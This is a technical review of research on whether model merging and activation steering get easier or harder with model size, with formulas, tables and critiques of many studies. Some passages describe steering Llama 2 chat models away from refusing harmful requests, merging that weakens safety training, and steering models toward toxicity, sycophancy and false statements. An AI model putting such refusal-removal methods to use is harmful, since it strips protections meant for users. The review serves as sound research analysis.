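Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models are easier to merge, meaning that they have lower loss for a given number of experts and need fewer experts to get close to the floor. Larger models would have lower loss even if merging did nothing. We can separate the two effects using the paper's results for plain averaging, taken as a mean over the nine domains.

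| | One expert | Nine experts | Gain from merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0.816 | 0.739 | 0.077 |
| 32B | 0.493 | 0.430 | 0.063 |
| Gain from size | 0.323 | 0.309 | |

With one expert, before any merging, the larger model's loss is already 40% lower than the smaller model's. With nine experts it is 42% lower, the figure Wang and colleagues emphasise. The gain from merging is slightly smaller in the larger model.

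Even that gain is measured against a baseline that favors merging. The one-expert figure is an average over all nine experts, so for algebra it mostly reflects experts trained on something else. The curve therefore shows the benefit of merging over picking an expert at random, not over picking the one trained on the relevant domain.

The fitted exponents show the same pattern. For averaging, β is between 0.27 and 0.47, so the floor clearly falls with size. The tail exponent γ is below 0.03 in eight of the nine domains and 0.14 in the other, code. According to the fitted curves, getting within 0.01 of the floor in code takes eight experts at 0.5 billion parameters and five at 32 billion. In biology it takes about 18 at either size, which is an extrapolation, since there were only nine experts to merge.

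The main fit did not allow γ to be negative, so it could not have shown a tail that grows with model size, and several estimates are at the zero limit. Wang and colleagues also published fits without that limit for five domains, and three of those fits have exponents very slightly below zero. The tail outside code can fairly be described as flat.

Yadav and colleagues divide each merged model's score by the expert's score, so a 64-billion-parameter merge gets no credit just for having better experts than smaller merges have. But a good base still raises the ratio. Suppose a small base scores 40 on a task, its expert scores 80 and the merge scores 60. A large base scores 80, its expert 90 and the merge 85. Both merges keep half of what fine-tuning added, but their normalised scores are 0.75 and 0.94. A large, instruction-tuned model may therefore look easy to merge because fine-tuning improved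 it little. The published tables omit the unmerged base's scores on the experts' own tasks, so readers cannot calculate what share of the improvement each merge kept.

Other researchers used nearly the same measure on open models and got mixed results. In *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on eight language-understanding tests from the GLUE collection and merged all eight experts. When they merged by averaging, the typical loss relative to the experts rose with size in Qwen2.5, from 13.7% at 3 billion parameters to 17.4% at 7 billion and 19.0% at 14 billion. In the older T5 family, it fell from 29.0% in the smallest model to 20.0% in the largest.

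Most of the rise in Qwen2.5's average loss comes from WNLI, a 71-question test of working out what a pronoun refers to. The 14-billion-parameter expert scored 84.5% on it and the merged model scored 12.7%, far worse than guessing between the two possible answers. Without WNLI, the average losses are 8.8%, 9.2% and 9.6%, which is almost no trend. Losses differ much more between tasks: on the 14-billion-parameter model, the loss was about 2% on sentiment analysis and 30% on recognising duplicate questions. In statistical tests, Cao and colleagues found that the task had a significant effect on the loss, but the merging method did not.

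Wang and colleagues' benchmark results are more favourable to larger models. They merged five experts built on each of two Llama models. On GSM8K, a school mathematics test, the best single expert built on Llama 3.1 8B scored 83.5% and the five-way merge scored 67.9%, so the merge kept 81% of the expert's score. With Llama 3.2 3B, the scores were 68.2% and 33.4%, so the merge kept only 49%. The gap between the models was smaller on the coding test HumanEval+, where the 8B merge kept 78% and the 3B merge kept 73%. The two models come from different releases and differ in more than size, so these results do not show how much of the gap is due to size.

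These tests also show the limits of cross-entropy as a guide to behaviour. Average benchmark accuracy on the 3-billion-parameter model stopped improving after about three experts. Wang and colleagues accept that benchmark scores level off earlier than the loss and do not claim that the law describes them. (Merging can also weaken a model's safety training, which a loss on mathematics and science text would not reveal.)

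### When a merge collapses

The scaling law describes an average over many merges, but an engineer usually needs one particular merge to work. Wang and colleagues report that results become more consistent with more experts, with the variance between sets of experts falling roughly as 1/k. The variance they measured fell much faster. For chemistry at 0.5 billion parameters, it dropped from 0.0385 with one expert to 0.00108 with eight, which is a 36-fold fall, while 1/k predicts an eightfold one. This is likely because the experts came from a pool of only nine. Any two different sets of eight from that pool share seven members, and under random sampling this overlap would turn an eightfold fall into a 64-fold one. The consistency is therefore weak evidence of how eight new experts from elsewhere would merge.

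The effect of merging also varies by expert, which the average does not show. In DARE merges, adding a mathematics expert lowered the loss on science text by 0.014 on average at 7 billion parameters but raised it by 0.013 at 32 billion. Adding a science expert lowered the loss at both sizes, by 0.117 and 0.073 respectively. These effects are small and come from one set of experts, but they suggest that adding an unrelated expert does not automatically work better in a larger model.

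Some merges fail completely. In *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models*, Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026) tested 22 merges from four model families. Fifteen scored within a point of the base model or beat it, and the other seven collapsed. When they averaged Alibaba's mathematics and coding versions of Qwen2.5-7B, the merged model's mean score on six benchmarks was 49.5, compared with 68.0 for the base model. The merged model also scored zero on four separate coding measures.

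The same pairing lost nearly as much at 7 billion parameters (18.5 points) as at 1.5 billion (19.2 points, from 56.3 to 37.1).

Lee, Eo and colleagues also devised a warning score that needs only the weights:

score = c √(I / K)

K is the number of experts and c is the strength of the merge. To compute I, the team rescales the task vectors to equal length, takes their variance across experts, and averages it over the weights in the MLP layers. I resembles the spread Σ in Wang and colleagues' theorem but omits the curvature. A threshold on this score caught five of the seven collapses and raised no false alarms. With the threshold fixed, the team predicted the outcomes of 14 merges before testing them and was right about 12. Both errors were merges that the score rated as safe but that collapsed. One of them combined a coding model with its own instruction-tuned version, which most engineers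 would probably have considered a safe pair.

Sign conflict predicted collapse poorly. The merges that collapsed tended to have less of it than the harmless ones, which is a problem for TIES because it is designed to resolve sign conflict. Cao and colleagues also found that measures of conflict between weights were almost unrelated to merging losses. All four of their measures are ratios or angles, so they don't capture how large the changes are. The two studies are consistent if the absolute size of the disagreement matters more than the share of weights that disagree.

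The experts' training is therefore central to the problem. Lee, Eo and colleagues trained two experts from Qwen2.5-1.5B, one on Japanese web text and the other on biomedical abstracts. At a constant learning rate (the size of each training step), the warning score grew roughly as the square root of the amount of training text. After a billion tokens each, the pair merged harmlessly. The team then raised the learning rate fivefold and continued training for up to another billion tokens. Both experts improved in their own fields, but their merge now scored 20.3 points below the base, as the team had predicted.

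The experiment supports the earlier conjecture that longer post-training makes models harder to merge, at least for one small model. It also helps explain why controlled studies look so encouraging. Wang and colleagues trained their experts with only two passes over modest datasets, whereas a company's coding model may have had far more training on top of its base model.

Lee, Eo and colleagues repaired the collapsed merges that their score had flagged. Their method averages the task vectors, keeps only about 0.1% of the changes and scales those down. This brought the 7-billion-parameter merge back to 67.8, essentially the base model's score, so the repair mostly prevents damage and adds little of what the two specialist models had learned.

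### Independently made experts

In most of these studies, one team trained all the experts with merging in mind. People who merge models at home usually download experts trained by strangers, which is a harder test of merging. Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (*A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, 2025) collected 12 public fine-tuned versions of each of four base models, with 3, 4, 8 and 8 billion parameters. They merged random sets of 2 to 12 versions and tested the merged models on 16 benchmarks.

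Of the six methods Hitit and colleagues tried, only task arithmetic reliably beat the base model, generally by less than 1% on average. TIES scored about the same as the base model, partly because the team ran it at a strength of only 0.1. The pattern was the same for all four models, so the 8-billion-parameter ones showed no visible advantage. Unlike the PaLM-2 study, this one asked whether merging improves a model's general ability. A merge could fail that test and still preserve several specialist skills.

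Wang and colleagues also tested their law on public Llama experts, nine for each of two model sizes. The fitted curve accounted for more than 99% of the variation at both sizes. But the smaller model had a lower loss with nine experts (0.722, against 0.733 for the larger model) and a lower fitted floor.

Differences between the pools of experts explain at least part of this. Five of the nine 3-billion-parameter experts came from MergeBench, a research project that builds experts for merging studies. The 8-billion-parameter pool mixed versions of Llama 3 with versions of Llama 3.1 and included a role-playing model. Merging public experts produced a curve of the same shape but showed no advantage for larger models. An engineer could use the law to decide when to stop adding experts, but not to choose between two base models whose available experts differ in quality.

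Cao and colleagues merged 25 random groups of eight models from a public collection of lightweight fine-tuned versions of Mistral-7B. In about two-thirds of the groups, the merged model scored more than 30% lower on at least one task than the expert for that task. Only one merged model stayed within 10% of the experts on every task.

### Merging in developers' own pipelines

Developers of large models do merge, but mostly in a much easier setting. They average checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at different points in a single training run. Song and Zheng give a standard bound that shows why this is safer. If θ₁ and θ₂ are two trained models and θ_avg is their average, then

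L(θ_avg) − ½ (L(θ₁) + L(θ₂)) ≤ (M/8) ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖²

where M limits how sharply the loss can curve. Halving the distance between the models cuts the worst possible damage to a quarter. Checkpoints from the end of one run are very close together, while specialists that have trained separately for a long time may be far apart.

The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a typical case, in which the developers averaged the last six pre-training checkpoints, giving more weight to the later ones. These checkpoints spanned only about 8 billion tokens. The averaged model was consistently better than any single checkpoint in that window, and the developers released it as the base model. A.X K2 is a mixture of experts, and averaging its router along with the other weights worked better than leaving the router out. This eases the worry that small edits will disrupt routing, but only for models as close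 together as these checkpoints.

The benefit of merging depends on the stage of training. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports that merging recent checkpoints of NVIDIA's mixture-of-experts model added 2 to 4 points across 12 benchmarks while the learning rate was constant. The advantage almost disappeared as the developers gradually lowered the rate over the last 5 trillion of 25 trillion training tokens. A plausible explanation is that smaller steps and averaging remove the same noise from the weights, so doing one leaves less for the other to remove. NVIDIA's team still chose a merged checkpoint as the final base model.

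*A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) compared 22 merged checkpoints with the one its team had already selected. Some merges ranked higher overall, and the plain average of the last 13 checkpoints ranked first, but they gained on some benchmarks and lost on others. The team concluded that merging was not a decisive source of extra capability and kept the unmerged model.

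Merging mixture-of-experts models also carries a practical risk that the theory leaves out. *Occamy-1.0* (2026) describes a 35-billion-parameter model that its developers made by averaging two checkpoints with the same architecture and ancestry. The two files could store equivalent expert subnetworks in different layouts, so averaging them directly could have combined parts with unrelated functions. Before merging, the developers converted both files to a common layout and checked that the matching parts pointed in similar directions. Their procedure cancels the merge if the match is weak or ambiguous.

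## Does activation steering get stronger or weaker with model size?

Studies disagree about whether activation steering gets stronger or weaker with model size. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (Ali, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that steering weakens as models grow. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) found that "newer, larger models are more steerable". Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in how researchers set the strength of the steering vector, where they add it and what they count as success. A team that controlled for these choices found no clear trend, but it tested too few models to rule one out.

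### Two opposite findings

Ali and colleagues used the chat versions of Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Their test questions each offered two answers to a harmful request, one refusing and one complying. They used the contrast between the two answers to make a steering vector for refusal at every layer, then added or subtracted it at one layer at a time and recorded how far the probability of the refusing answer moved. To the results at each model's best layer, they fitted the curve

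y = 0.081 + 2.4 e^(−0.42x)

where x is the number of parameters in billions and y is the peak effect. The curve gives 0.208 at 7 billion parameters, 0.091 at 13 billion and 0.081 at 70 billion, or about 21, 9 and 8 percentage points. Nearly all of the fall comes between the two smaller models.

The team fitted the formula's three constants to three models. A curve with three constants can usually pass through all three points, so a close fit is no evidence that the relationship is exponential. Below about 2.3 billion parameters, the curve predicts a change of more than 100 percentage points, which is impossible.

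Ali and colleagues suspect that larger models "drown out" the vector because more computation follows it. This is plausible, since a vector of fixed length becomes a smaller part of the residual stream as later layers add to it. But the team did not test this explanation, and it does not fit the results well. The effect fell by more than half from the 7-billion-parameter model to the 13-billion one, which has only eight more layers. It fell little further in the largest model, which has another 40.

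Steering away from refusal worked better than steering towards it at all three model sizes. Ali and colleagues attribute this to safety training, which had already pushed the chat models close to maximum refusal and so left more room to steer them away from it. They add that this needs testing on behaviours other than refusal.

Beaglehole and colleagues tested far more behaviours, with 512 concepts including moods, fears and places. Their models included Llama and DeepSeek, according to UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements*. A follow-up by Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026), one of whom also worked on the first study, gives a reason for caution about the result. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* kept the 512 concepts but changed the method for extracting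 the vectors.

The original method compares prompts that begin with an instruction, such as to personify someone afraid of marriage, with prompts that don't. It reads the activations at one fixed formatting token near the end of the prompt. On Llama 3.1 8B, steering with this method worked for 49% of the concepts. Choosing the formatting token that attended most to the instruction, separately at each layer, raised the success rate to 78%, and further changes raised it to about 95%. For fears alone, switching from one fixed formatting token to another raised the success rate from 10% to 75%.

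The model's weights were the same throughout. If changing the extraction recipe can nearly double one model's score, a gap between a small and a large model under a single recipe may only reflect which model the recipe suits better.

### Making strength comparable

In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) examined how much such choices matter in 17 open-weight models from five developers, ranging from 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. For each concept, they made a steering vector by contrasting sentences about it with neutral ones. They added the vector while the model processed neutral prompts and measured how much the model favoured the concept's words over those of a paired concept. For Paris, the target words included "Eiffel" and "French", and the paired concept was Tokyo.

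The team first ran an uncorrected procedure on five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They used the same raw coefficient and relative depth in every model and recorded only the probability of the concept's first token. Steering appeared to get steadily stronger with model size.

A raw coefficient is a poor unit because both the steering vector and the residual stream differ in length from model to model. In the Qwen3 models, the same coefficient displaced the stream by anything from 12% to 27% of its length. Wu, Zhao and Chen therefore set the strength as a fraction of that length:

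x′ = x + c ‖x‖ u

Here ‖x‖ is the length of the stream, u is the steering vector rescaled to length one, and c is the normalised strength. With c = 0.2, steering adds a vector of length 10 to a stream of length 50, and a vector of length 100 to a stream of length 500.

Raw lengths can differ even more between families. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026), the vectors tuned to change a model's answer had a length of 211 in a Qwen model and 20 in a Llama model. Compared with how far each model's own activations move when the prompt calls for the other answer, the vectors were 77 times as large in Qwen and 26 times as large in Llama. Two vectors that are equal on one measure can therefore be unequal on another. Wu, Zhao and Chen acknowledge that their normalisation makes models easier to compare but does not guarantee an equal functional dose.

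### Why a fixed setting misleads

Even in normalised units, a stronger push is not always more effective. Wu, Zhao and Chen found that the effect rises with strength, peaks at a low or moderate value, and then falls as the push disrupts the rest of the model's output.

For example, they asked Llama 3.1 8B for an everyday story in two sentences. At c = 0.2, the Paris vector moved the story to a Parisian street with the sun rising over the Eiffel Tower. At c = 0.35, the model wrote "Parisian" over and over. The usable range is also hard to guess. *When Is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) tested 150 concepts on three small models and found that the range varied widely with the concept, prompt and method. In two of the models, one method of extracting the vector needed coefficients about 20 times larger than another did.

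An inverted U can create a size trend in either direction. Suppose a small and a large model both follow

effect = 10 × (c/p) × (2 − c/p)

where p is the strength at which the effect peaks. Both can reach a maximum of 10, but p is 1 for the small model and 2 for the large one. At c = 0.5, the small model scores 7.5 and the large one 4.4, so steering seems to weaken with size. At c = 1.5, they score 7.5 and 9.4, and it seems to strengthen. Only a comparison at each model's own peak shows that they are equally steerable.

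The best layer to steer also varies between models. Ali and colleagues found the strongest effect on refusal about 40% of the way through Llama 2. In the Qwen3 models, concept steering worked best about 80% of the way through, the deepest option in the main search. Davarmanesh and colleagues found that information about a concept was generally concentrated in the middle layers of Llama 3.1 8B. In Llama 3.3 70B, it was mostly in a small group of earlier layers, while in the 14- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models it was towards the end. An engineer who steers the middle layer of a small model may therefore need a different layer in a larger one.

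Wu, Zhao and Chen dealt with both problems by choosing the layer and steering strength separately for each model. They divided 24 concepts into four groups, found the best of 15 combinations on three of the groups, and scored it on the held-out fourth. They repeated this until every group had been held out once. Scoring a combination on the same concepts used to choose it would have inflated the result, since the best of 15 may owe some of its score to chance.

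A concept passed if steering with its vector shifted probability towards its own words, steering with the paired concept's vector shifted probability towards the paired concept's words, and steering with random vectors did neither. The average effect in the last column is the shift in log-probability towards the concept's words and away from the paired concept's.

| Qwen3 model | Concepts passing at a fixed setting | Concepts passing at a held-out setting | Average effect at a held-out setting |
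|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 50% | 71% | 9.4 |
| 1.7B | 88% | 100% | 17.2 |
| 4B | 25% | 79% | 6.9 |
| 8B | 50% | 79% | 13.2 |
| 14B | 25% | 75% | 13.1 |

The held-out pass rates are higher and much steadier than those from the fixed setting, where steering seems to collapse above 1.7 billion parameters. The fixed setting was two-thirds of the way through the network, which was too shallow for every model. Its results also came from an initial set of only eight concepts, so a single concept could change a pass rate by 12.5 points.

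### What "no detectable trend" means

With normalised strength and held-out operating points, the average effect rose by 0.31 for each doubling of model size, with a 95% confidence interval of −0.11 to +0.73. The models range from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, or about 4.5 doublings, so the estimated total gain is 1.4, on an average effect of about 12. At the top of the interval, the gain would be 3.3, or more than a quarter of the average effect. The data are therefore compatible with a slight decline, no change or a moderate improvement. Wu, Zhao and Chen reach the same conclusion and estimate that ruling out a slope of 0.3 would take three to four times as many concepts or models.

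Even this interval is probably too narrow for a conclusion about size in general, because it comes from resampling the concepts and treats the five models as fixed. The models differ from one another much more than the slope predicts, with an effect of 17.2 at 1.7 billion parameters and 6.9 at 4 billion. Counting each model as a single data point gives nearly the same slope, with an interval of about −3.7 to +4.3. Each Qwen3 size is also a separate training run, which adds differences unrelated to size.

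The team attributes the original upward trend to a combination of raw units, the first-token measure and the fixed operating point, and concludes that correcting any one of them removes it. Their published breakdown supports a narrower claim. They tested raw and normalised units, each with fixed and held-out operating points, but used the corrected measure of success in all four cases. None showed a significant trend, so changing the measure was enough to remove it. The breakdown doesn't show whether normalising the units alone would also have been enough. With raw units and a fixed operating point, the slope was +0.22, with an interval of −0.02 to +0.62 that only just includes zero. The displacement in raw units rose and fell irregularly across the five model sizes, so it can't by itself explain a steady rise.

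The firmer finding is that steering still works in large models, with a clearly positive effect in all five models of 24 to 72 billion parameters. In some families the effect was much smaller in the larger model. It was 4.5 in Llama 3.1 70B compared with 11.0 in the 8B version, and 4.9 in Qwen3-32B compared with 13.1 in the 14B. In Gemma 2 it was slightly larger in the 27B model (22.9) than in the 9B (21.0). The team searched only six settings for the largest models, so it may have missed the best ones, and it sensibly does not infer a trend from these figures. Repeating the full search on the larger models would be useful.

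The scores also do not measure whether the steered model can still write. The lowest strength in the main search was 0.25, not far below the 0.35 that ruined the Paris story, so some comparisons may use strengths that nobody would choose in practice.

### Does the critique undermine the Llama 2 result?

Wu, Zhao and Chen point out that raw units can produce a false decline as easily as a false rise. This weakens the Llama 2 result but doesn't overturn it, because they did not repeat the experiment.

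A badly chosen layer is unlikely to explain the decline, because Ali and colleagues tried every layer. They picked the best layer using the same questions they reported results on, which tends to exaggerate the effect. But the 70-billion-parameter model has the most layers to choose from, so its effect should have been exaggerated the most, making the decline look smaller.

The choice of steering strength is the weaker point. The team set each vector's length to the average length of the activation differences used to make it, without relating it to the length of the residual stream, and did not report trying other strengths. If that length was close to the best strength for the 7-billion-parameter model but far from the best for the other two, the curve would fall even if all three models were equally steerable.

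The choice of measure could also matter, because the same push can change a probability by different amounts depending on how high the probability already is. A push that raises a 50% chance of refusal to 73% raises a 90% chance to only 96%. If the larger models started closer to certainty, steering would look weaker in them.

In Llama 2, moving the same steering recipe from the 7-billion-parameter model to the 13-billion one cut its effect by more than half. This doesn't show that larger models are harder to steer at their own best settings. *AntiPaSTO* (2026), which trains its edits instead of computing them directly, also found larger models harder to steer with default settings. After a search for better settings, only Llama 3.1 8B remained hard to steer.

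### Newer comparisons within model families

A study of tool use shows directly how the trend with model size can depend on steering strength. A language model acting as an agent calls a tool, such as a calendar or a weather service, by writing the tool's name. In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) made a steering vector for each pair of tools from a few example requests and used it to switch the model from one tool to the other. These were the results for 20 pairs of tools in Google's Gemma 3 family:

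| Gemma 3 model | Switched at strength 0.5 | At 0.7 | At 1.0 | At 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 30% | 45% | 85% | 100% |
| 4B | 0% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| 12B | 20% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| 27B | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

At a steering strength of 0.7, steering seems to improve greatly with model size, but at 2.0 size makes no difference. Qwen3 showed the same pattern, with the smallest model rising from 50% at 0.7 to 100% at 2.0. In these tests, smaller models mostly needed stronger steering. The exception was a Gemma model with 270 million parameters, which stayed at 20% even at a strength of 3. Without steering, it chose tools no better than chance, so the vector had little to redirect.

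These models showed no inverted U, possibly because the team applied the push only once, just before the model began writing the tool's name. The 4-billion-parameter Gemma base model was an exception, as its success rate fell from 80% at strength 1.0 to 65% at 3.0. Instruction tuning made a large difference here, as it did in merging. On a harder list of 15 tools at strength 0.7, it raised the success rate from 27% to 56% for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 62% to 78% for the 27-billion-parameter one.

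The larger models scored close to the maximum possible on that list, which was 79%, or 165 of the 210 ordered pairs. The rest could not switch because the edit could change only the first token, and four of the tools had names that began with the same one. On a list of real airline tools, the success rates of the four Gemma models, from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters, were 60%, 57%, 70% and 47%. These rates show no steady improvement with size, but with only 30 trials per model, this is weak evidence.

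Tests on longer outputs have found the opposite. In *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026) steered OLMo 2 models of 7 and 32 billion parameters towards toxicity, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and two kinds of false statement. They scored up to 256 tokens of output for success, coherence and variety of wording. On a combination of these three scores, the smaller model did significantly better in eight of the 16 combinations of behaviour and extraction method, and the larger model did in two. The smaller model also did better on success alone.

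Deshpande and colleagues warn that two models from one family cannot establish a general rule. They also used the same range of steering strengths for both models and averaged the results, so it is unclear how the models compare at their best settings. Since they steered every layer, the deeper model received more edits at any given strength. As a side effect, stronger steering mostly shortened the smaller model's responses but consistently lengthened the larger one's.

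Other evidence is more limited and mixed. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) finds that the number of steerable concepts in the older Pythia models grows with size, then levels off. But AE Studio's *Endogenous Steering Resistance* gives preliminary evidence that larger models more often recover from steering partway through a response.

By contrast, the forum post *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, which also used Gemma 3, found that the range of steering strengths that changed a model's answer without ruining the model narrowed with size. It tried to make the models answer "owl" when asked what type of bird a caracara is (it's a falcon), and used their scores on five simple coding questions to check whether they still worked. The larger models became incoherent before they gave the wrong answer.

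The experiment was small, with a vector made from a single pair of words, and the author presents it as a warning sign rather than a thorough test. It also tested a very different kind of change from the tool study, in which most models switched tools easily. The author suspects that larger models store facts more redundantly, across more layers, which makes them hard for a single vector to override. If so, the effect of size depends partly on what the vector has to override, and the same large model could be easy to steer towards a different tool but hard to steer towards a false belief.

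## Can anyone tell in advance where steering will fail?

In small models, researchers can use measurements that take minutes to predict fairly well which behaviours and concepts will respond to steering. They are much worse at predicting which individual prompts a steering vector will push the wrong way. Most of the evidence comes from models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

### Vectors that push the wrong way

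A vector can have a healthy average effect and still do the opposite of what its maker wants on many prompts. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, were the first to measure this prompt by prompt. They steered Llama 2-7B-Chat and Qwen1.5-14B-Chat on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly about a model's personality and opinions. Each question has one answer that shows the behaviour and one that doesn't, and the model's leaning is

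m = logit(answer that shows the behaviour) − logit(other answer)

where a logit is the raw score a model gives a token before converting scores to probabilities. The team steered at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line to m. They called the slope of the line steerability. If the slope is negative, adding the vector makes the behaviour less likely, and the prompt is anti-steerable.

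For example, one set of questions tests for short-sightedness by offering $10 now or $100 in a week. If adding a vector for short-sightedness makes the model less likely to take the $10, that prompt is anti-steerable.

In several of the 40 sets, almost half of the prompts were anti-steerable. A vector with no consistent effect would also push about half of the prompts the wrong way, so a rate near 50% means the vector is nearly useless for that behaviour, not that it reliably reverses the behaviour.

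The answer format caused part of the variation. Tan and colleagues had balanced the training questions so that the answer showing the behaviour was A as often as B. Even so, many vectors worked much better when that answer was one particular letter, and which letter worked better differed between behaviours. A vector that mostly pushes towards "B" would help on half of the questions and hurt on the other half. In many sets, though, most of the variation had no known cause.

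Datasets that were hard to steer in one model were usually hard to steer in the other. The rank correlation was 0.77, where 1 would mean the 40 datasets ranked in the same order in both models. Tan and colleagues conclude that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. The results suggest that switching models will often not help when a behaviour steers badly, though two models are too few to establish a rule.

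The team also tested prompts with added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Vectors made without these instructions mostly kept working, though less consistently in Qwen than in Llama. They tended to transfer less well the more the instructions changed the model's unsteered behaviour. The relationship was weak, but it is awkward for users, who usually steer a model to get behaviour it doesn't normally show.

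*The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) explains the erratic results in terms of curvature. Behaviour is extremely sensitive to small changes in the steering vector along some directions in activation space, and the later layers' response to such changes varies erratically from input to input. On this account, a vector that is right on average can still be unreliable because it has a small component along one of these directions.

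### Two signs in the activations

Changing the type of training prompt did not prevent steering failures in tests on Llama 2-7B-Chat. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) compared seven types, using 36 sets of questions. The types differed in whether they included an instruction, five worked examples or an answer already filled in. All seven had the intended effect on average, and none was clearly best. Steering still had the opposite effect on about a third of the test prompts, with rates for individual behaviours ranging from 3% to 50%.

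The seven prompt types produced quite different vectors for the same behaviour, with cosine similarities ranging from 0.07 to 0.86 (1 means two vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are perpendicular). Yet Braun's thesis, which extends the paper, shows that behaviours that steered well with one prompt type generally steered well with the others. The correlation was above 0.8 for many pairs of types. For individual test prompts it was much lower and sometimes negative, so which questions go wrong depends partly on how the user makes the vector. A forecast can therefore be reliable for a behaviour overall but not for a single prompt.

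The first of Braun's two predictors is directional agreement. Each training pair i gives an activation difference dᵢ, and the steering vector v is the mean of these differences. Then

agreement = mean of cos(dᵢ, v)

If two differences are (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), their mean is (1, 0) and the agreement is 0.995. If they are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the agreement is only 0.71, because their mean, (0.5, 0.5), points 45 degrees away from each.

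The other predictor measures how well the two groups of activations separate along the steering vector. Let p⁺ be the positions along v of the activations that show the behaviour, and p⁻ the positions of those that don't. The separation is

d′ = |mean(p⁺) − mean(p⁻)| / √(½ (var(p⁺) + var(p⁻)))

If the group means are 2 units apart and each group has a standard deviation of 0.5, d′ is 4 and the groups barely overlap. Raising the standard deviation to 2 lowers d′ to 1, and the groups overlap heavily.

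Across the 36 behaviours, higher values of both measures correlated with larger average effects and fewer anti-steerable prompts. In the six most steerable sets, steering had the opposite of its intended effect on between 9.5% and 22.5% of test prompts, depending on the type of training prompt. In the six least steerable sets, it did so on about half. Even for the behaviours that look best on these measures, steering would therefore fail too often for many uses.

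Higher directional agreement also does not always mean better steering. When Braun added instructions to the training prompts, the activation differences pointed in such similar directions that ten pairs were enough to produce a nearly stable vector for most behaviours, but these vectors steered no better than the others. Much of the extra agreement probably came from the instruction, which every pair shared. Directional agreement is therefore useful for comparing behaviours when the prompts are built the same way, but not for choosing how to build them.

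The two groups must also separate along the steering vector. Trained classifiers separated them almost completely along other directions, even for behaviours that steered badly, so a classifier's accuracy poorly predicts how well a behaviour will steer.

### Methods that did not carry over

Many steering methods work best on the models their inventors chose. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three published methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with roughly 1.5 to 70 billion parameters.

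One of the methods, DoLa, works without a vector by comparing the final layer's probabilities for the next token with those implied by an earlier layer and favouring tokens whose probability has grown. The original DoLa paper reported results only for the first Llama family. In the new tests, DoLa raised the original Llama 7B's accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from 26% to 32%. It made no difference to Llama 2 7B or Llama 3 8B, and it lowered Qwen 2 72B's accuracy from 44% to 39%.

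DoLa assumes that factual knowledge builds up gradually across the layers. Da Silva and colleagues found instead that the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers rose sharply at the same layer, so comparing the final layer with an early one does little to distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

The other two methods are meant to replace worked examples in the prompt. A model shown five countries with their capitals will usually give the capital of a sixth. A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads on such prompts, and the user adds it to the stream when the prompt has no examples. An activation "task vector" is the whole activation at one layer after a prompt with examples, and it replaces the activation in a new prompt. It is unrelated to the task vectors used in merging, which are differences between two sets of weights.

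The team tested both methods on 11 tasks, including antonyms, past tenses and translation. They compared each model's accuracy after the edit with its accuracy when given five examples.

| Method | Model and task combinations that recovered at least 50% of five-example accuracy | At least 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, default settings | 47% | 20% |
| Function vectors, after a search for better settings | 76% | 52% |
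| Activation task vectors | 69% | 35% |

These figures are on the high side because they use the best layer for each combination. The gap between the first two rows is the drop from reusing the default settings on a new model. Even after an extensive search over layers, strengths and numbers of attention heads, almost half of the combinations fell short of 90%.

Da Silva and colleagues found that activation task vectors were steadier in larger models and worked reasonably well in all seven models with at least 13 billion parameters. Function vectors showed almost no such pattern. Post-training improved function vectors on average but made activation task vectors worse. Nothing the team examined in the models' architectures, including depth, width and vocabulary size, explained which models would fail. (Gemma 2 9B behaved very differently from the rest, possibly because Google trained it to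 imitate a larger model.) A model's published specifications are therefore little help in choosing a steering method.

### The linear-accessibility score

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* proposes a score that a user can compute before steering anything. A model's last step multiplies the residual stream by a fixed matrix to get a score for every token. Applying the same step to an earlier layer, a technique called the logit lens, shows which token the model would choose if it stopped there. The linear-accessibility score of a layer is

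A = (prompts whose top token at that layer is correct) / (all prompts)

If a layer already gives the right word for 41 of 100 questions about whether a place is in Europe or Asia, its score is 0.41.

The experiment used 24 concepts, each a choice between two words, and five models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. A concept's highest score at any layer correlated with the largest rise that steering produced in the target word's probability, with rank correlations between 0.86 and 0.91.

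Some of this correlation comes from concepts with scores near zero, which hardly responded to steering. They raise the correlation without helping anyone choose among the rest. For concepts scoring above 0.1, the correlation was only about 0.5 in Pythia-2.8B and Gemma 2 2B, though it stayed between 0.84 and 0.93 in the other three models. In those two models, the score is therefore better for ruling concepts out than for ranking the ones that remain. In Gemma 2 2B, for example, steering raised the target's probability by 4 percentage points for "plant or animal", which scored 0.49, and by 15 points for "solid or liquid", which scored 0.21.

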